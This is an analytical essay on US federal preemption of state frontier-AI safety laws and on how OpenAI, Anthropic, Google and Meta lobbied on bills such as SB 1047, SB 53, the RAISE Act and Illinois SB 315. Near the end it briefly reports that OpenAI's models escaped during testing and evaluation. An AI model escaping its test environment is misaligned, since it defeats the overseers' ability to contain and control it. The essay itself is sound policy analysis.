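
The method works because a frontier developer sells the same model everywhere. California, New York and Illinois have only about a fifth of the US population, but anyone can read a safety plan published for Californians. A company that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours has little reason to investigate it more slowly for California. Congress has also already borrowed from the states, as Bullock found that some transparency provisions in the June draft were copied almost word for word from SB 53.

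If left alone, this process raises the minimum standard over time, because the strictest state sets the standard in practice and any other state can exceed it. Illinois did so by adding audits, which OpenAI accepted. Lehane now lists three essential elements for state laws: a published safety plan with risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. That is much more than OpenAI would accept from the states in March 2025.

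But Lehane also wants states to stop there. He warned of "policy creep" if they added more, and of "mission creep" if they took on national security or highly technical reviews. A state law requiring officials to test models before release would fall outside his common framework. OpenAI therefore already treats the shared standard as close to a maximum, but states are free to ignore that limit unless Congress passes a preemption clause.

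Lehane argues for uniformity on the grounds that a patchwork of state laws confuses consumers and takes engineers away from safety work. How much of a problem a patchwork creates depends on how the laws differ. If one state requires a report within 72 hours and another within 15 days, a company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. But it could not comply with both if one state required it to publish its test results and another forbade it. Companies can handle almost all the differences between the three laws by following the stricter rule, and the extra cost is small for companies with revenue above $500 million. Fifty different audits of the same model would be a real burden, but so far only Illinois requires an audit.

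### What each side wants

OpenAI supports a federal law that overrides state laws on the same frontier risks. It would leave other subjects to the states, and Lehane names the protection of young people, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education. He also writes that federal and state efforts should "reinforce one another". This is compatible with a federal override only if states help enforce the federal rules or limit themselves to those other subjects.

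According to Quartz, Anthropic wants state AI rules to stay in place unless Congress passes a law at least as rigorous as the framework the company published in June 2026. Anthropic would let such a law override state laws, including stricter ones.

It is also hard to judge whether a federal law is rigorous enough, because a bill can be stronger than another in one respect and weaker in another. The June House draft would have licensed auditors, which no state does. But it gave companies 15 days to report most incidents, five times as long as New York and Illinois allow, and the Future of Privacy Forum thought its penalties might be less stringent. Anthropic's October draft bill had weaker safeguards for evaluators' independence than its June framework, so it is doubtful that the bill met the company's condition.

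The advocates' coalition wants any federal law, however strong, to be a floor that states can exceed. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft turned the states' current floor "into a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, said instead that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which is closer to Anthropic's condition than to the coalition's demand.

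### A rule for hospitals

The effect of preemption depends heavily on a few words in the federal law. Suppose a state bars hospitals from using an AI agent unless, before the model's release, an outside assessor tested how often it reveals patients' records. The table starts with the broadest preemption clause and ends with a federal floor.

| Clause | State laws it would override | Does the hospital rule survive? |
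|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most laws that restrict or regulate AI systems | No |
| A clause using "relating to" | Any law connected with AI development | No |
| June 2026 draft | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development | Probably not |
| A clause using "expressly regulates" | Laws that regulate AI development on their face | Perhaps |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reports | Yes |
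| Federal floor | None that are stricter than federal law | Yes |

The June draft has this result even though the rule is addressed to hospitals and the draft exempted laws on how people use AI, because the draft counted testing before release as part of development, and the hospital could not obey the rule unless the developer had arranged the test. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as whom it names. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate.

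On this reading, the June draft would have overridden far more than the three frontier safety laws. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly have overridden part of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, along with California's AB 2013, which requires developers to summarise their training data. It might also have overridden state laws that protect children from harmful chatbots, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

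The FRONTIER clause in the U.S. House of Representatives text would not override the hospital rule, because leaked records would rarely amount to a catastrophe as the bill defines one. The clause also explicitly protects state laws on minors. If the state required a test of whether the agent could shut down a hospital's computers and kill patients, the clause would probably override that requirement. The state could argue that the duty falls on hospitals, but the bill protects rules for users only if those rules impose no testing or release duties on developers.

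If hospitals tested the agent themselves after buying it, only the moratorium would override the rule. But few hospitals could do this well, and by then the model would already be on the market.

The July clause is narrowly worded, but it overrides state law even for developers the bill does not regulate. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". However, the bill's duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the clause covers anyone who builds an AI model. If a company trained a dangerous model with less computing power, it would have no federal duties, and no state could require it to hire an auditor. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so this gap would grow as training became more efficient. Congress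 could close it by overriding state law only for developers that the federal law covers.

The sponsors had replaced the broad June override, which would have ended after three years, with a narrow July one that had no expiry date. The difference in duration may be smaller than it looks, since a temporary override can become permanent, as the ban on state internet taxes did.

### Capacity in Washington and speed in the states

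Bullock makes the best independent case for national rules. He argues that if AI becomes as dangerous as many experts fear, someone will have to regulate it in great technical detail, and only the federal government has the money, the experts and the access to secrets. Building that capacity takes years, so the work should start now. He gives the example of auditing, where Illinois lets each company pay its own auditor and barely specifies what a good audit involves. That invites the same undemanding audits he expected under Anthropic's draft. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke the licences of those that were too lenient.

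In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) also argue that Congress should act rather than the states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. A California inspector cannot read intelligence about a foreign attack or negotiate with the Chinese government.

These are good reasons for a federal law but weaker reasons for overriding state laws. Congress could license auditors and fund federal testers while New York kept collecting incident reports. The national security argument supports keeping states out of a few decisions, such as which foreign customers may use a model. The stronger argument for preemption is that one state could end up deciding for the whole country. If California banned a model, its developer might withdraw it everywhere, even though Californians are less than an eighth of the population.

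Supporters of state rules argue that Congress has done too little. An article published by the New York State Senate, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, complained in 2025 that Congress had "done almost nothing" about the public's concerns. The law professor David Rubenstein argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) that unless Congress acts, states have a political opportunity and even a moral duty to protect their citizens. States can also try different rules and learn from one another, which CSIS found they were doing with frontier AI.

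Bullock also worries that broad preemption would block the laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be harder to deny. He is less concerned about the existing state laws, which are modest and which he would happily exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects. States have found it much easier than Congress to legislate on AI, so broad preemption could leave the country with the rules of 2026 long after they had become inadequate. Although he judged the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, he therefore thought that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

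Whether it is better to support a federal law that overrides state laws or hold out for a federal floor can depend on what the states would do, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that over three years, state laws alone would provide 15 units of protection, an overriding federal law 24, and a federal floor 30. The overriding bill has a 60 per cent chance of passing and the floor 30 per cent. Supporting the overriding bill adds 5.4 units on average (60 per cent of 9), while holding out for the floor adds 4.5 (30 per cent of 15). But if the states would strengthen their laws enough to provide 20 units by themselves, the gains fall to 2.4 and 3, and holding out is better.

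The November election has probably made Congress more likely to pass a federal floor, but Trump, who has been trying to override state AI laws since 2025, is probably no more likely to sign one. If he will sign only a bill that preempts state laws, Democrats could offer him Bullock's exchange, in which each federal duty replaces only the state duties on the same subject.

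## Do companies lobby for what they ask for in public?

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect it from state AI rules. Seventeen months later it asked California to make the state's AI safety law stricter. Either the company's views or its tactics had changed. One way to tell is to compare what each company asked for in public with what it did when legislators were considering a specific bill.

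### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels, 2022 and 2023

Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency aloud at the Senate hearing of May 2023, but his written evidence was milder. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. Registration is weaker than licensing because officials learn that a model exists but cannot refuse it. He also wanted companies to test their models internally and externally before release and publish the results.

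A month later, Time magazine published documents about OpenAI's earlier lobbying in Europe, obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, which classed systems as "high-risk" according to how people might use them and would give their providers duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that three OpenAI employees told Commission officials in June 2022 that they feared general-purpose systems would fall into this class.

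In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper in which it argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". It opposed an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same result, so it cannot be attributed to OpenAI alone.

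The documents do not quite show that OpenAI said one thing and did another. A Future of Life Institute table of companies dates this lobbying to 2023, but the white paper came two months before ChatGPT and eight months before the Senate hearing. GPT-3 would probably have fallen below any threshold Altman had in mind, so he could consistently want licences for future models and light rules for GPT-3. One of the white paper's requests could also plausibly have improved safety by letting providers make urgent safety updates without waiting for a new assessment.

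Altman's behaviour after the hearing is harder to defend. Later that month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the act, though he soon withdrew the threat. He had proposed a fairly demanding system in Washington, where nobody had written a bill, but the company mostly asked for less in Brussels, where a law was close. A Commission official told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like" at the 2022 meeting.

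### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first American bill to test the companies' stated willingness to accept regulation. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut their models down. The legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

OpenAI opposed the bill. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI objected that outside evaluations and incident reports would hinder innovation and that the bill might drive research abroad. Altman had asked for external testing the year before. OpenAI responded that the federal government should make such rules, which is a reasonable view, but Congress had no comparable bill near a vote, so in practice OpenAI was choosing between this law and no law.

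Some OpenAI staff disagreed with the company's opposition to SB 1047. Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that a group of them signed an open letter supporting the bill, and that the company's strategy chief had told employees they were free to do so. OpenAI reportedly suspended plans to expand its San Francisco offices while it pressed for a veto. It declined to comment on those plans.

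In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted them to remove the attorney general's power to sue a company over poor safety practices before any disaster happened, and to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. In August legislators narrowed the power and dropped the agency. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this and still had concerns.

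Anthropic therefore weakened the bill and then gave it lukewarm support, which was more than OpenAI, Google or Meta gave. Its request is in tension with Amodei's later call, in June 2026, for a government power to act before harm occurs. He explained that nobody in 2024 knew what form the risks would take. That is a better argument against detailed technical rules than against enforcement, because legislators can create a power to sue over negligent precautions without predicting the disaster.

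Google warned that the bill would burden developers, and Meta complained that its requirements were too broad. Elon Musk was the only head of a frontier developer to support it plainly. He called it a "tough call" but wrote that California should probably pass it, even though the law would have applied to his own company, xAI. He had founded xAI only the year before and was suing OpenAI at the time, so he had reason to favor a law that slowed the leading developers.

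### The turn of 2025

By early 2025 OpenAI wanted voluntary testing instead of licences. That March, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Axios that there had been a "vibe shift" and that "maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity". In May, Altman told the Senate that he favoured "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025), and he rejected the kind of government approval he had proposed in 2023.

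Lehane said the change came from people understanding the technology better. He also told Axios that OpenAI's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going". The new administration had just scrapped Biden's order and wanted fewer rules, so OpenAI's position moved in the same direction as the government's.

Google and Meta also asked for federal law to override state AI laws that year. Anthropic opposed the proposed moratorium on state laws both in public and in its private lobbying, although this put the company in conflict with the White House and its main competitors.

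### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Scott Wiener's milder SB 53 gave the companies a second chance to accept a California law. Constantin (2026) recalls in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI opposed this bill too. In August 2025 the company urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to federal testing. That would have spared OpenAI most new duties.

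Lehane later wrote that the company had "worked to improve SB 53". A company can negotiate over the wording of a bill it opposes, but whether the changes were improvements depends on what one wanted from the bill. Winshell found that the final text had lost safety and liability provisions. Anthropic endorsed this text on 8 September 2025. After the legislature passed the bill, Meta called it a step in the right direction.

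New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Two trade groups with ties to Google and Meta, Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. Jack Clark, who then led Anthropic's policy work, also criticised the bill as too broad and said that large fines for minor technical breaches could endanger smaller companies. The sponsors replied that it covered only developers that had spent over $100 million on training. David Sacks now makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's own proposals, and Anthropic responds much as the bill's sponsors did.

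Before signing the act in December, Hochul rewrote it to resemble SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the rewritten act, and Lehane praised her for "harmonizing" the two states' laws. The companies' support for this version doesn't show that either had come to support the bill New York's legislators passed, because Hochul had removed much of what made that bill different from SB 53.

### OpenAI's endorsements in 2026

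OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill, SB 315, is better evidence that the company changed its position. OpenAI objected to outside evaluation in 2024 but later endorsed this bill, whose main new requirement was an annual independent audit (Perlo, 2026, *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits*).

The industry had also influenced the bill's aim. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that Illinois legislators were seeking a "de facto" national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". The legislature finished work on the bill two weeks after the sponsors announced it on 13 May.

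OpenAI next asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had fought in 2025. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported on 22 August that the company wanted the law amended "to expand safeguards". According to a Ukrainian article, *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for signs of serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI cited "recent incidents", a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

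This is the best example of OpenAI asking for a duty that no legislature was about to impose. But California's legislative session was due to end on 31 August, which left very little time to act on it. The test will be whether OpenAI supports the same amendments in 2027, when legislators can vote on them.

On chatbot rules, OpenAI moved from competing with advocates to negotiating. When the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure in 2025, OpenAI introduced a less extensive one of its own. The two later merged their proposals, although other child safety groups objected to the result. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, September 2026) describes the company's part in negotiating a state chatbot law named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. A company facing a lawsuit over such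 a death has strong reasons to be seen supporting new rules, so this case is weak evidence of its views on frontier safety.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta have made fewer public promises that their lobbying could contradict. Google lobbied the EU in 2022 and 2023 to put duties on businesses that use general-purpose models instead of those that build them. In 2024 it objected to the pre-deployment evaluations that SB 1047 would have required. Demis Hassabis's 2026 proposal for testing by a standards body is therefore a real change, although the tests would be voluntary at first and Google has not yet had to decide whether to support a bill that makes them compulsory.

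Meta has been the more consistent opponent. It tried to exempt open models from the strictest parts of the EU act, objected to SB 1047 and supported overriding state laws. Three groups linked to Meta opposed the RAISE Act: the two trade associations and the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development. Lobbying through associations makes a company's position harder to trace, because an association may take the position of its most hostile member, and any other member can say it would have been more flexible.

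### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of the networks, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wanted light regulation and a national standard that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. The network raised $125 million in 2025, according to Lapowsky.

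Public First wanted stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network, and that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to it, on condition that the non-profit did not spend the money on elections. Even with that condition, the donation could free up other money for campaigns. For example, a group that receives $10 million for its policy work can spend $10 million of its other money on elections.

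In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said it had not donated to any super PACs or candidates. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal, adding that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that it had no "visibility into their operations".

The statement does not mention non-profits or ballot measures. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists OpenAI among companies and individuals that together gave over $180 million to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. That total does not show how much, if any, came from OpenAI itself. Lapowsky also reports that Lehane had a say in creating Leading the Future, and cites The Information's finding that he gave it informal advice. If so, OpenAI's chief lobbyist was closer to the group than the company's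 statement suggests. Meta reportedly put tens of millions of dollars of its own money into super PACs for state elections.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the main author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge counts slightly less, $21.3 million for the two sides together, which is about two-fifths of everything the networks spent on primaries. Some of the advertisements attacked Bores for his former job at the data company Palantir, which had worked for the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's funders.

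Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against regulation. But it left OpenAI in an odd position, because Lehane had praised the RAISE Act in December and the company's president was helping to pay for a campaign against its author. Stan (2026) argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that the apparent contradictions disappear if the constant aim is to influence who writes the rules. OpenAI's wish for a national law that overrides state rules on frontier risks overlaps with the super PAC's programme. But OpenAI also asks for mandatory duties, and nothing in the super PAC's public record shows that it would accept them.

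After the primaries, the networks became cautious. By late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million. It also reports a watchdog's complaint alleging that the network broke disclosure rules when it passed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies.

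AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains why the groups' success rates are a poor guide to their power. Cryptocurrency super PACs, which Leading the Future copied, spread money among candidates who were going to win anyway and then count them as victories. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

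### Do companies wait until a bill is likely to pass?

Critics suspect that companies endorse a bill only when they can no longer stop it. If so, endorsements should come late and go mostly to bills that become law. The table lists each public position alongside the bill's progress.

| Date | Company | Position | Stage of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | OpenAI | Asks for a narrower EU AI Act | Draft, nine months before the Parliament's vote |
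| June 2024 | Google, Meta | Object to SB 1047 | Passed the Senate, in Assembly committees |
| July 2024 | Anthropic | Would support SB 1047 if amended | In the Assembly |
| 21 August 2024 | OpenAI | Opposes SB 1047 | One week before the Assembly's vote |
| 21 August 2024 | Anthropic | Thinks SB 1047 probably worthwhile | One week before the Assembly's vote |
| 26 August 2024 | Musk (xAI) | Supports SB 1047 | Two days before the Assembly's vote |
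| 5 June 2025 | Anthropic | Opposes the moratorium on state laws | Passed the House, 26 days before the Senate removed it |
| June 2025 | Anthropic (Clark) | Criticises the RAISE Act | Around its final passage |
| June 2025 | Trade groups tied to Google and Meta | Ask for a veto of the RAISE Act | Awaiting the governor |
| By early September 2025 | OpenAI | Opposes SB 53 | Before the final vote |
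| 8 September 2025 | Anthropic | Endorses SB 53 | Five days before the final vote |
| December 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Welcome the rewritten RAISE Act | Governor had agreed to sign or had signed |
| Between May and early July 2026 | OpenAI | Endorses Illinois's SB 315 | Between its announcement and its signing |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Asks for a stronger SB 53 | Already law, with days left in the session |

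OpenAI's record fits the suspicion fairly well. It praised the RAISE Act only after the governor had settled its contents, and the Illinois bill was never likely to fail, so a company would have gained nothing by opposing it. Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives the votes as 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July.

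OpenAI's support for the bill could also be why those votes were so one-sided. Legislators find it easy to vote for a safety law when the companies it regulates do not object, so a company's endorsement may help a bill pass, even if the company endorsed it because it was already likely to pass.

Anthropic's record fits this pattern less well. It wrote a letter favouring SB 1047, a safety bill that Newsom vetoed. It endorsed SB 53 the following year, in the last week of the session, when he might still have vetoed that bill too. It also opposed the moratorium on state AI laws after the House had passed it but before the Senate voted.

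Late endorsements are weak evidence of opportunism, because legislators keep changing a bill until the end of the session and a careful company waits for the final text. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 came just as late as Anthropic's qualified support. Suppose that an opportunistic company, which backs only bills that are likely to pass, always endorses late, and that a sincere company endorses late four times out of five. Each late endorsement then multiplies the odds of opportunism by 1.25, and three of them roughly double the odds. Someone who began undecided would now think the company is opportunistic with a probability of about two in three.

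In federal proposals, companies asked for more when a law looked more likely, though with so few cases this could be coincidence. OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, two days before Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft. The companies asked for least in the accord of 29 September, when a law looked unlikely. Amodei asked for speed limits in November, after an election that made strict legislation more likely.

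### New capabilities as an explanation

The companies can reply that their requests changed because the technology did. OpenAI's August request supports this, since the company asked for monitoring during testing after its models had escaped at that stage. A company that only wanted to look cooperative could have asked for something vaguer. Anthropic also asked for much more in June 2026, two months after it restricted Mythos. Trahan, who has no AI company to protect, said that Mythos persuaded her to act.

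But capabilities cannot explain why OpenAI wanted less regulation in spring 2025 than in May 2023, because its models had become far more powerful. Its requests had shifted in the same direction as the political situation. Anthropic's change was smaller, but capabilities cannot explain it either. Its October 2026 bill was weaker than its June framework had suggested, although its models had not become less dangerous in between.

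New capabilities and new politics can together shape what companies ask for. An incident may convince executives that a rule is necessary, while the chance of a law determines how much they ask for and when. Separating their effects would require a period in which AI became visibly more dangerous while legislation became less likely, or the reverse. The spring of 2025 came closest. OpenAI changed its position with the politics, while Anthropic did not and opposed the moratorium.

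### What private lobbying hides

The table contains only positions that somebody made public. A company can praise a bill in a press release while its lobbyists ask for a higher threshold or a longer deadline. American lobbying reports do not reveal this, because they list the subjects and bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not which side it took or what wording it proposed. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so a reporter cannot obtain a senator's correspondence the way Perrigo obtained the Commission's.

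OpenAI's 2022 white paper and Anthropic's 2026 draft bill are two of the few private texts to become public, and both were weaker than the companies' public statements had led people to expect. Private proposals may usually be weaker, or the weak ones may be more likely to become public because officials and journalists are more interested in documents that embarrass a company than in ones that match its speeches. Two documents are too few to show which explanation is right.

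In its June statement, OpenAI asks readers to judge its policy views "by what we say and do publicly". That test is too generous for legislators, who also receive companies' private requests. Without a new law, a committee could publish every amendment that a company proposes to an AI bill and name the company.
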